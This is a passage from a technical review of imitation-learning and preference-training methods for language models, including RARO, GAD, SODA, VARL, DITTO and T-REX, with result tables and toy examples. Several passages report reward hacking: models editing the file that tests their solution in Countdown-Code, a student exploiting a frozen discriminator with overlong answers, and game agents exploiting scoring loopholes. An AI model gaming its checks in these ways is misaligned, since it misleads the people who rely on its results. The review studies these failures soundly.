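The table gives the best round of iterative DPO and the better of two versions of RL-Logit. For poetry, GPT-5 scored each poem from 0 to 100 and separately chose between the model's poem and the published one.

| | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry score, 7B | Wins against published poems, 7B |
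|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Cloning | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Rationalisation | 12.5% | 34.5% | 48.6% | 57.7 | 5.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 33.0% | 36.9% | 66.5 | 5.1% |
| RL-Logit | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| RLVR | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | – | – |

On Countdown, iterative DPO did not improve the cloned model, and accuracy dropped to 32.2% by the third round. On DeepMath, it made the cloned model worse at both sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the cloned model had already scored below the starting model. The demonstrations contain only final answers, so cloning may have taught the model to answer without working through the problem, and DPO on the same answers couldn't reverse that.

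The implicit reward did relatively better on poetry. With a 3-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 69.8 in its third round, well above cloning's 57.4 and close to RARO's 71.9. RARO still beat the published poems more often, 17.2% of the time compared with 6.6% for DPO. DPO's scores also varied a lot between rounds. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they were 48.6, 10.3 and 29.3.

On Countdown, most of RARO's advantage over cloning came from reasoning. The cloned model's accuracy stayed at 40.7% however many tokens it could write. RARO did worse than cloning with 256 tokens (33.1%), matched it with 512, and rose to 54.4% with 2,048 and 61.3% with 4,096.

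All the methods used the same starting models and data split, and Cai and colleagues chose each final model by its validation score. But RARO differs from cloning and DPO in more than its critic, since it also learns from its own current answers and trains the reasoning that precedes an answer. RL-Logit is a closer control because it also reasons and uses reinforcement learning, and RARO beat it on every task. In poetry, though, one of RL-Logit's two versions was handicapped because it gave the same reward whenever the log-probability of the expert's answer fell below −10, as it would for almost any poem.

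RARO came within about 3 points of RLVR on Countdown, where a critic can check an answer with simple arithmetic. The gap was about 9 points on DeepMath, where checking an answer can mean solving the problem. This fits the earlier suggestion that a separate reward model helps most when judging is easier than producing. Pairing the policy's answer with the expert's may also make judging easier. If the two final answers match, the critic can't tell them apart and its best choice is a tie, so a right answer reliably earns the policy 0.6.

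The critic is also useful after training. It picked the winner of each match in a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. SPIN's implicit reward can also rank finished answers, but for a reasoning model this would again require summing over chains of thought.

### Imitating a model through its text

A stronger language model can also serve as the expert. Users of a commercial model often see its text but not its probabilities, so they can't compute a divergence from it directly. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats learning from the text alone as adversarial imitation, in a method called GAD (Generative Adversarial Distillation).

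GAD uses the same pairwise logistic loss as SPIN, but applies it to a discriminator that is a separate network from the student model. Training starts with one pass over the data, in which the student clones the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to tell them from the student's. The student then writes eight answers to each prompt, the discriminator scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The discriminator then trains on the new answers.

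The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real conversations. The original experiments compared GAD with cloning but not with a preference loss. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares GAD with a simpler method that uses a preference loss. The method collects one answer per prompt from the untrained student, briefly trains the student to clone the teacher, and then runs DPO with the teacher's answers preferred to the student's original ones.

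The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter student. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer that GPT-4o itself had written, and a score of 50 means the two were equally good. The first test set resembles the training prompts, and the other three come from different sources.

| Test set | Student before training | Cloning | GAD | SODA | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
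| Dolly | 47.6 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| SelfInst | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| Vicuna | 49.1 | 49.5 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 49.9 |

GAD beat cloning on all four sets, and its advantage was larger on two of the three unfamiliar ones. Human judges also preferred its answers to those of cloning and the original student, with GAD winning more than half the time and losing less than 30% in almost every comparison. The cloned student shared more short phrases with the teacher but scored lower, which suggests that it had copied wording at the expense of quality.

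GAD's answers to the LMSYS prompts averaged 414 tokens, compared with 320 for cloning and 329 for the teacher. Ye and colleagues also chose the training checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. If GPT-4o gives longer answers higher scores, part of GAD's lead comes from length.

SODA's results weaken the case for a separate reward model. Across four students and four test sets, it matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 cases, with an average lead of 0.9 points. Both used the same models, data and judge, but the GAD scores were taken from the original paper rather than rerun, so differences in setup could account for such a small lead. Replacing SODA's rejected answers with newer ones partway through training made the results worse. Newer answers are supposedly one of GAD's advantages, and they had helped in the original SPIN experiments.

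A separate reward model has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With a 3-billion-parameter student, judging answers in pairs gave a score of 48.9, compared with 47.9 for judging them singly. A discriminator larger than the student didn't help. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the learned reward depends on which student answers the discriminator trains against. Its method steadies GAD's reward by retaining earlier comparisons.

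### Demonstrations alongside a correctness check

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right but not whether it is written well. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines such a check with a discriminator trained on demonstrations. Its method, VARL, multiplies the two rewards, so an answer that fails the check receives zero, and one that passes receives the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from the demonstrations.

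Suppose all three replies in the example about Thursday's meeting pass the check. An ideal discriminator gives A, B and C rewards of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.17, and the model's average reward is 0.38. The average would reach its maximum of 0.5 if the model matched the expert. The shortfall from 0.5 is proportional to the bounded chi-squared divergence that LS-IQ minimises.

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. In the first, a model fixed bugs in short programs, with human fixes as demonstrations. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, similar to RLVR, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. RLVR tended to rewrite the whole program, even though the prompt told it not to. Both methods started from a model that had not trained on the human fixes, so RLVR never learned from them. The result therefore shows that using demonstrations helps, but not whether training a discriminator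 on them works better than using them in another way.

The other two tasks are a better test, because RLVR started from a model that had already cloned the demonstrations. For short stories, the check was whether another model judged a story better than a human one. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, and RLVR did slightly better. But more than half of RLVR's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones in tone and style.

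In the third task, Countdown-Code, a model could pass by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by editing the file that tests its solution. About 10% of the demonstrations cheated by editing the file. After cloning and RLVR, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty for departing from the cloned model. With VARL, it cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. When cheating became common during training, the discriminator could classify it as the model's output, so the reward for it fell. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them worked less well on this task, because a cheating answer still received the reward for passing.

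The discriminator's input also affects how stable training is. When Damani and colleagues gave it whole stories, it relied on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Training was steadier when they gave it summaries of plot, style and tone.

Without the correctness check, VARL's discriminator kept the bug fixes small but didn't improve accuracy, and it barely improved accuracy on Countdown-Code. RARO improved accuracy in mathematics from demonstrations alone. Its critic reasons before deciding and compares the expert's answer with the policy's, whereas VARL's discriminator classifies one output at a time without reasoning. RARO lost most of its advantage when Cai and colleagues removed either feature, so the ability to judge an answer may matter more than whether the judge is a separate network.

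## The assumption that the expert's answer is better

Demonstration-preference methods label the expert's answer as preferred before anyone has compared it with the model's. The assumption behind that label comes in two strengths. The *average assumption* is that the expert earns at least as much reward as the model on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}[r(x,y)]\ge\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')].$$

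The *pairwise assumption* is that every expert answer is better than every answer the model samples for the same prompt.

Suppose the toy rewards of $\log3$, $0$ and $-\log5$ measure the true quality of replies A, B and C in the example about Thursday's meeting. The average assumption then holds, but the pairwise assumption does not. If the expert and the model each write one reply, the expert's is better 63% of the time, the two are the same 26% of the time, and the model's is better 11% of the time.

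The derivation of SPIN's loss needs only the average assumption, because its game compares average rewards. The logistic loss then treats every pair as if the pairwise assumption held. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in their method, DITTO, and point out that the pairwise loss is an upper bound on a loss that uses only averages:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)\le\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E,\,y'\sim\pi}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big].$$

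For the toy rewards, the left side is 0.292 and the right side is 0.471. The bound holds, but the two losses favour different rewards. Multiplying the rewards by ten brings the left side almost to zero and raises the right side to 1.86, because the 11% of pairs with the wrong label now contradict the rewards much more strongly.

DITTO also ranks answers from later versions of the model above answers from earlier ones. This relies on another assumption, that each round of training improves the model on average. Shaikh and colleagues say that nothing guarantees this, though they usually saw it happen.

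### When the label is wrong

Suppose the request is for an email moving a meeting to Friday at 10 am. The expert types "10 pm" by mistake, while the model writes the same email with the right time. Before training, the model gets the time right 90% of the time. Training gives this pair the same initial weight as any other. With $\beta=1$, once the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.049, the odds of "10 pm" have risen twentyfold and the model makes the mistake 69% of the time.

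Cloning would copy the mistake too, and with either method more demonstrations can correct it. If the author makes this mistake in 1% of emails and the model in 10%, the pairs in which only the model is wrong outnumber those in which only the author is wrong by 11 to 1. But if the author makes it in 15% of emails and the model still in 10%, the pairs in which only the author is wrong are more common, by 1.6 to 1. Training then reinforces the mistake, and more data won't help. The author's emails may still be better on average, but that doesn't guarantee that the model improves in every respect.

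Often neither answer is wrong. The author might write "Could we do Friday at 10?" and the model "Would Friday at 10 suit you?" A human judge could call this a tie, as RARO's critic can, but if the label depends on the source, the author's answer always wins. With many emails, the model learns from the pairs how often the author uses each phrase, which is what imitation requires, but with one email per request it learns to avoid a good sentence. Li and colleagues, who describe SPIN as adversarial imitation, argue that its implicit reward tends to overfit to such pairs because nothing in the method regularises it.

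### Learning to recognise the source

The label records who wrote an answer, so anything that distinguishes the expert from the model can earn reward. Suppose 90% of the author's emails end with a particular sign-off, compared with 10% of the model's. The author gets the date right 95% of the time and the model 90%. If the two features are independent, an ideal classifier adds up their log-ratios:

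| Email | Sign-off | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the sign-off, wrong date | 2.20 | −0.69 | 1.50 |
| Lacks the sign-off, right date | −2.20 | 0.05 | −2.14 |

The email with the wrong date scores far higher, although the author is more careful about dates than the model. This score is correct for the classifier's task, since the sign-off is much better evidence of who wrote the email than the date is.

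Such marks are easy to find. Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of someone's writing and asked it to pick which of two other texts the same person had written. It was right 82% of the time when the alternative came from another person and 99% when the alternative came from GPT-4. Length can also be a mark, as it was for VARL's discriminator when it read whole stories.

Whether this matters depends on the task. DITTO aims to reproduce a personal style, so the sign-off is part of what the model should learn. For a model that should give correct medical information, it is a distraction. New samples from the model also reduce the problem, because once the model uses the sign-off as often as the author does, the sign-off no longer distinguishes the model's text from the author's. A reward model that is no longer updated keeps rewarding the sign-off, however often the policy already uses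 it.

### Choosing different answers to compare

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, tried to reduce this problem by changing which answers the reward model learns from. They compared three choices:

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Expected problem |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Original model | The sources differ, so style can dominate |
| Demonstrations | Cloned model | The sources differ and the gap in quality is smaller |
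| Cloned model | Original model | Little difference in source |

They expected the second choice to be the worst. Cloning has already removed much of the difference in quality, which leaves the reward model with mostly differences in style. SPIN uses this choice in its first iteration.

In the third choice, the reward model's training data contains no demonstrations. The reward model learns how cloning the demonstrations changed the model, and the developer then uses it to change the model further in the same direction. This works only if cloning is imperfect, because a perfect clone would write exactly as the expert does, and the first and third choices would then give the same reward model. Even an imperfect clone picks up some of the expert's mannerisms.

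Sun and van der Schaar used GPT-4's answers as demonstrations for two tasks, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, with GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma as the models. To test each reward model, they had the cloned model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Separate, publicly available reward models then scored the chosen answers. The third choice did best of the three and matched or beat a reward model trained on human comparisons.

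GPT-4 also compared the chosen answers with ordinary answers from the cloned model. On harmlessness, it rated the chosen answer better 68% of the time and the ordinary one better 18% of the time. On helpfulness, the figures were 93% and 3%. Since GPT-4 had written the demonstrations, some of this difference may reflect a bias towards its own style.

However, the simple approach of running DPO with GPT-4's demonstrations preferred to the original model's answers worked better on both tasks than DPO on the human comparisons. A reward that partly reflects where an answer came from can still be useful if the expert is much better than the model.

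### Ranking the model's own answers

In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, Tian and Goel (2025) object to both approaches. They argue that rejecting every sample discards the differences between good and bad ones, and that using a cloned model's answers as the preferred ones means training an extra model without any guarantee that each of its answers will be better than the original model's.

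Their own method compares the model's samples with each other. In their traffic simulations, the model sees one second of a recorded scene and generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. It generated 64 continuations of each scene. Tian and Goel ranked these by their distance from what the real road users did, then paired the 16 closest, as preferred, with the 16 furthest. Both continuations in a pair come from the same model, so the preferred one can't be identified by its source.

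The distance compares features of each road user's behaviour over time, including collisions (which have the largest weight), distance from the edge of the road, clearance from others, control effort and speed. It uses optimal transport, which matches the moments of one sequence to those of the other so that the total difference between matched moments is as small as possible.

The table compares the method with several alternatives. Realism measures how likely the recorded outcome is under the model's simulations, and higher is better. Position error is the average distance between the recorded paths and the closest simulation, and lower is better.

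| Training | Realism | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| Recording preferred to every sample | 0.720 | 1.539 |
| Samples ranked by position alone | 0.714 | 1.379 |
| Cloning the samples closest in features | 0.723 | 1.428 |
| Samples ranked by features | 0.739 | 1.413 |

Training the model to prefer the recording to every sample did not improve realism and increased the position error. Tian and Goel found that the model already gave the recordings a much higher likelihood than its own samples, because it had trained on them. Further training raised the recordings' likelihood even more but hardly changed the relative likelihood of good and bad samples. The resulting model agreed with the feature ranking on only 52% of pairs, close to chance, compared with 84% for the model trained on that ranking.

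The 84% figure favours their method, since it measures agreement with the ranking the model trained on. Realism is a more independent measure, but it uses the same features. The results also depend heavily on which features the developer chooses. Realism fell to 0.710 with only progress and to 0.705 with only comfort, both below the untrained model's score.

This method replaces the assumption that the expert beats every sample with the assumption that samples closer to the expert are better. That assumption can fail when closeness is measured by position, which produced the smallest position error but lower realism than no training. Ranking email drafts by how many words they share with the author's email would be a similar mistake, because it would penalise a good email that used different words. A developer would need features that capture what makes an email good, and those are harder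 to list than the causes of a bad traffic simulation.

### Matching the expert and outscoring the expert

If the expert's answer is always better, it is hard to see how the model could surpass the expert. SPIN is designed to stop when the model matches the expert's distribution. Li and colleagues argue that all methods of this kind, including self-play on demonstrations, can improve a model only up to a limit set by what they imitate.

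This is right about unlimited improvement, but matching the expert's distribution and exceeding the expert's average score are different things. A perfect match gives the same average score under any reward. An imperfect match can score lower or higher:

| Policy for A, B and C | Average reward | Total variation from expert |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | −0.59 | 0.4 |
| Expert (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0 |
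| One exact SPIN step with $\beta=0.5$ (0.85, 0.14, 0.01) | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Always A (1, 0, 0) | 1.10 | 0.4 |

The policy that always writes A has the highest score, yet it is as far from the expert in total variation as the original model is. SPIN can therefore outscore the expert by overshooting, but only because this example assumes that the expert writes better answers more often than the original model does. If the expert differs mainly in adding a sign-off, overshooting produces more sign-offs instead.

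A model can also outscore an expert who makes random mistakes. If an expert picks the right action 90% of the time and errs in a different way each time, a clone that always takes its most likely action will be right every time. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) mention this possibility but expect the gain to be slight. Sun and van der Schaar's cloned model scored higher than GPT-4's demonstrations on harmlessness, but they note that GPT-4 declined some test queries, which may have affected its score.

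### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

A larger improvement requires information about which direction is better. Suppose someone ranks three drafts of an email, from best to worst, that are 60, 120 and 200 words long. A reward that falls with length explains this ranking and scores a 30-word draft above all three. It also scores an empty email highest, so the extrapolation that lets a model surpass its examples can take it too far.

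T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) applies this idea to control tasks and video games. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) fits a reward to a ranking of attempts, using a Bradley-Terry loss on each attempt's total reward, and then maximises that reward with reinforcement learning. Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, which limits the policy to roughly the demonstrator's level. SPIN's reward also becomes flat once the model matches the expert, whereas T-REX keeps the same reward as the policy surpasses the best demonstration.

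D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), by Brown, Goo and Niekum, produces the ranking without a judge. It clones the demonstrations, makes the clone take random actions some of the time, and ranks attempts with less randomness higher. All the ranked attempts come from one policy with different amounts of noise, so the ranking doesn't compare two unrelated sources.

The table gives scores on Atari games. The two experiments used different demonstrations, all from partly trained agents, and each score is the best of three training runs.

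| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks, including two with simulated robots. The demonstrators were deliberately mediocre, though, which left plenty of room for improvement. The Q*bert scores are less impressive than they look because T-REX's policy found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge, and D-REX's exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. On Hero, T-REX's learned reward extrapolated poorly and the policy scored nothing.

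T-REX also outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games when the rankings were imperfect. These rankings came from paid workers who watched pairs of attempts and picked the better one, and they were right on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. When trained on recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises T-REX for needing someone to rank the attempts, and D-REX for relying on performance falling steadily as noise increases, which may not hold in complex tasks. It also criticises both for fixing the reward before training the policy, because the policy may then reach states where the reward is unreliable.

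Brown, Goo and Niekum give a condition that guarantees a higher average score than the demonstrations. The best possible policy must outscore them by more than

$$\varepsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount per step. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so the highest possible total is 100. If the demonstrations' total is 40 below the best policy's, the learned reward has to be within 0.2 of the true one in every state, even when $\varepsilon_\Phi$ is zero. If the demonstrator is already optimal, the condition can't hold because no policy can do better.

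### DITTO's condition for surpassing the demonstrator

Shaikh and colleagues adapt this result to language models. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest $J$, $\hat\pi$ the policy that DITTO produces, and $\mathcal{D}_E$ the set of demonstrations. Their lemma guarantees that $\hat\pi$ has a higher average reward than the demonstrations if

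$$J(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[r]>\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

As in the derivation of DPO, $J(\hat\pi)=J(\pi^*)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$. Substituting this into the condition and cancelling the remaining KL term leaves $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]>\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[r]$, which is the lemma's conclusion. The lemma is therefore true, but its condition is its conclusion in a different form.

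In the toy prompt, with $\beta=1$ and the original model as the reference, $\pi^*$ is the expert's distribution and $J(\pi^*)=0$. If the demonstrations reflect the expert's average, the left side is $-0.498$. For the policy that always writes A, the right side is $0.511-1.609=-1.099$, so the condition holds by a margin of 0.60. That policy's average reward is 1.10, which exceeds the expert's by the same amount.

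A developer can't check the condition for real emails, because the true reward and the best policy for it are unknown. Anyone who knew the reward could instead score the two sets of emails and compare the averages.

The lemma also conflicts with another of DITTO's assumptions. Shaikh and colleagues define the expert as the policy with the highest possible average reward, so no model can exceed it. A model could still score higher than the seven emails in the training set if those emails happened to be worse than the author's average. Their automatic evaluation can't show whether a model writes better than the expert, because it measures which text is closer to the author's own writing, and an email better than anything the author would write could lose.

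## How much data and computation each approach needs

On the hopper task, GAIL learned from about 200 recorded steps but took 25 million steps of its own, so researchers could call it sample-efficient or sample-inefficient depending on which number they mean. Counting four requirements separately helps avoid this confusion. Demonstrations take an expert's time. Human comparisons take a judge's time, usually less for each item. Policy samples are the answers or attempts that the model produces during training. Text samples require only computation, while robot samples also take time and involve wear and risk. Training time is how long the whole run takes on given hardware, including generating samples.

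### Bounds on the number of demonstrations

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound takes an error rate as given, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach that rate. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues worked out that number in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) for tasks with a fixed list of $|S|$ states and a reward between 0 and 1 at each of $T$ steps. In these tasks, what the expert does in one state reveals nothing about what it does in any other.

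If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, cloning copies it perfectly in every state that appears in the demonstrations, and all its errors come from states that don't. With $n$ demonstrations, the chance that the expert is in such a state at any one step is at most about $|S|/n$. The chance that it has reached at least one such state by step $t$ is about $|S|t/n$. If the learner never recovers from a mistake, adding up these chances over all $T$ steps gives a loss of order $|S|T^2/n$.

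No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does. In an unfamiliar state, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads. Sometimes the developer can supply the second kind of information, for instance with an accurate simulator. Rajaraman and colleagues designed MIMIC-MD for that case. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert exactly in every state that appears in the first. It then uses the second half to estimate where the expert goes after leaving those states, and picks the policy that best matches these estimates. This reduces the loss to order $|S|T^{3/2}/n$, or $T\sqrt{|S|/n}$ if that is smaller.

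In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved that the power of $T$ in the first of these rates is the best possible. They also compared imitation with reinforcement learning, where the learner has no expert but sees the reward for its own attempts. The table applies the rates to a task with 20 states, 5 actions and 100 steps, in which the learner may lose at most 5 of the 100 possible points.

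| What the learner has | Loss, up to a constant | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, or an expert to question | $\lvert S\rvert T^2/n$ | 40,000 demonstrations |
| Demonstrations and known transitions | $\lvert S\rvert T^{3/2}/n$ | 4,000 demonstrations |
| Rewards but no expert | $\sqrt{T^3\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/n}$ | 4,000,000 attempts |

$|A|$ is the number of actions. The rates leave out constant factors, so the ratios are more meaningful than the counts. Knowing the transitions reduces the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of $\sqrt T$, which is 10 here. One demonstration replaces about a hundred scored attempts, although that ratio depends on $|A|$ and the acceptable loss.

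GAIL addresses the known-transitions problem, but it has to learn about the transitions by running the policy. It therefore uses policy samples to reduce the number of demonstrations it needs. It may not achieve the full reduction, because it matches the expert's overall behaviour without having to copy the expert's action wherever that action is known. Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary matching methods fall short of the $T^{3/2}$ rate for this reason.

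Comparisons can also replace some policy samples. Sikchi and colleagues point out that a learner can use a ranking of recorded attempts to tell which of two behaviours is better before trying either. Their rankings took no human time because they came from a reinforcement learning run with the true reward, but similar rankings for emails would need a judge.

### How far the bounds carry over to text

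The $\sqrt T$ saving probably doesn't extend to text, even though developers of language models know the transitions exactly. A driver who strays off the road can steer back onto it, but text forms a tree, so once the model has written a token that the expert didn't write, it can't return to a demonstrated state. The proof of the saving also requires an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. For an expert who varies, as a writer does, the 2020 paper's guarantee with known transitions is no better than its guarantee when they are unknown.

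The counts are useless for text because every unfinished email is a separate state, which makes $|S|$ enormous and the bound vacuous. The bound grows with $|S|$ because it assumes that a learner can't apply what it learns in one state to another. A language model can, so Foster and colleagues' bound, which doesn't depend on the number of states, describes it better.

One result from the 2021 paper is closer to the situation in text. If the reward comes only at the last step, the transitions are known and the expert is optimal, the loss can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ however long the task is. If the transitions are unknown, having an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst-case loss. The proof of the $1/n$ result covers only tasks with three states, so it is at most a hint that assuming a good expert could reduce the number of demonstrations needed for text.

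### DITTO with seven texts per author

Shaikh and colleagues designed DITTO for people who will supply fewer than ten demonstrations. It starts from a model that already follows instructions and works as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrations briefly, and stop while the training loss is still well above zero, before the model has memorised them.
2. Have the current model write ten answers to each demonstration's prompt.
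3. Build batches of comparisons. In 70% of them, the expert's text beats an answer from the current model. In 20%, it beats an answer from an earlier version, which Shaikh and colleagues call a replay comparison. In the remaining 10%, a later version's answer beats an earlier version's.
4. Train on these comparisons with DPO's loss, always using the cloned model from step 1 as the reference.
5. Return to step 2 after ten training steps, and finish after forty.

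With seven demonstrations, this method takes about 280 model answers. It trains on about 960 comparisons, in 40 batches of about 24. Some comparisons are repeated, and none needs a human judge. SPIN's original experiments, by contrast, used 50,000 prompts.

The main test covered twenty authors, ten who had written emails and blog posts and ten who had written news articles. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model for each author, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral Instruct. They then used GPT-4 to compare two generated texts with a real text by the author and pick the more similar one.

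In a second test, sixteen volunteers each wrote four emails, two for each of two tasks. The models then wrote emails for two new tasks, and the volunteers chose between these emails without knowing which method had produced each one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won against the others in the same column.

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | Volunteers' emails |
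|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, prompt written by the volunteer | – | – | 46.9 |
| Mistral, no examples | 27.3 | 18.1 | – |
| Mistral, examples in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 | – |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 | – |
| Cloning | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |

DITTO had the highest win rate in all three tests. Its leads were all statistically significant except the one on emails and blog posts over GPT-4 with examples. It beat cloning by 15 points on emails and blog posts, 9 on news articles and 13 with the volunteers. The paper gives its average lead over SPIN as 20.2 points in the introduction but 9.3 in the results. The win rates in the table support the 20.2 figure.

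DITTO was also more consistent across authors. On emails and blog posts, its win rate stayed between 58% and 82%, while cloning's ranged from 18% to 86%. Consistency may matter more than the average win rate to someone with only seven texts, because they have little spare data for checking whether training worked.

The volunteers' choices are the strongest evidence, since GPT-4 tends to favour text that resembles its own. But there were only sixteen volunteers, and many were doctoral students used to prompting language models. Each method was in only 128 comparisons. DITTO won 88 of its comparisons and cloning won 71.

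### What more samples and demonstrations contribute

Shaikh and colleagues changed one part of DITTO at a time and measured the win rate on emails and blog posts.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No comparisons between model versions | 68.1% |
| No replay comparisons | 63.6% |
| All model answers generated at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated each round | 45.8% |

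Sampling new answers from the improving model added about 13 points. Ranking later versions above earlier ones added only 2, so little of the gain depends on the doubtful assumption that every round improves the model. Updating the reference model, as SPIN does, lowered the score most, which probably explains much of SPIN's poor result here. With so few demonstrations, a fixed reference limits how far the model can drift towards memorising them.

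They also varied the amounts of data and computation. Each figure below is the relative improvement in win rate over the smallest amount tested.

| Change | Improvement |
|---|---|
| From 1 round of new answers to 4 | 31.5% |
| From 2 answers per demonstration to 10 | 21.1% |
| From 1 demonstration to 2 | 5.0% |
| From 1 demonstration to 3 | 11.9% |
| From 1 demonstration to 7 | 15.4% |

Over these ranges, extra computation helped more than extra demonstrations. Three demonstrations gave most of the benefit of seven. But generating more than ten answers per demonstration made little further difference, and running more than six rounds made the model worse.

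The cohesiveness of the demonstrations also seems to matter. A language model scored how cohesive each author's texts were, and the scores correlated with DITTO's advantage over prompting at 0.42. Seven emails to colleagues may therefore be more useful than a mixture of emails, recipes and essays, though a correlation across so few authors is weak evidence.

These small numbers don't include the data used to train the starting model. Shaikh and colleagues also applied behavioural cloning to a version of Mistral that hadn't learned to follow instructions, and its texts won only about 10% of comparisons with DITTO's. They suspect that a handful of demonstrations can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person.

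### Demonstrations compared with human preferences

One author also judged 500 pairs of answers, so that demonstrations could be compared directly with choices between answers. Shaikh and colleagues trained one model with DITTO on four of this author's emails, and others with DPO on up to 500 of the judged pairs. Training on 500 pairs brought no improvement when the original Mistral model had written the answers. Pairs written by a model that had already cloned the four emails did help, but 500 of them were still not enough to match DITTO.

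The original model's answers were all far from the author's style, so choosing the better of two gave little information about what the author wanted. Ranking a model's own samples worked better in Tian and Goel's traffic simulations, where the model could already produce continuations close to the recordings.

The result comes from one person and a few short, jokey emails. Each win rate is based on only 20 comparisons, so its standard error is about 11 percentage points. Comparing the number of emails with the number of choices also exaggerates the saving, because an email takes longer to write than a choice takes to make. The saving would still be large if an email took five minutes and a choice thirty seconds, since four emails would take 20 minutes and 500 choices would take more than four hours.

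Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) did a much bigger study, *Balancing the Budget*, on how to divide a budget between demonstrations and ordinary preference pairs. They cloned the demonstrations first and then applied DPO to the preference pairs. Their more than 1,000 training runs covered summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, with between 100 and 20,000 examples in total.

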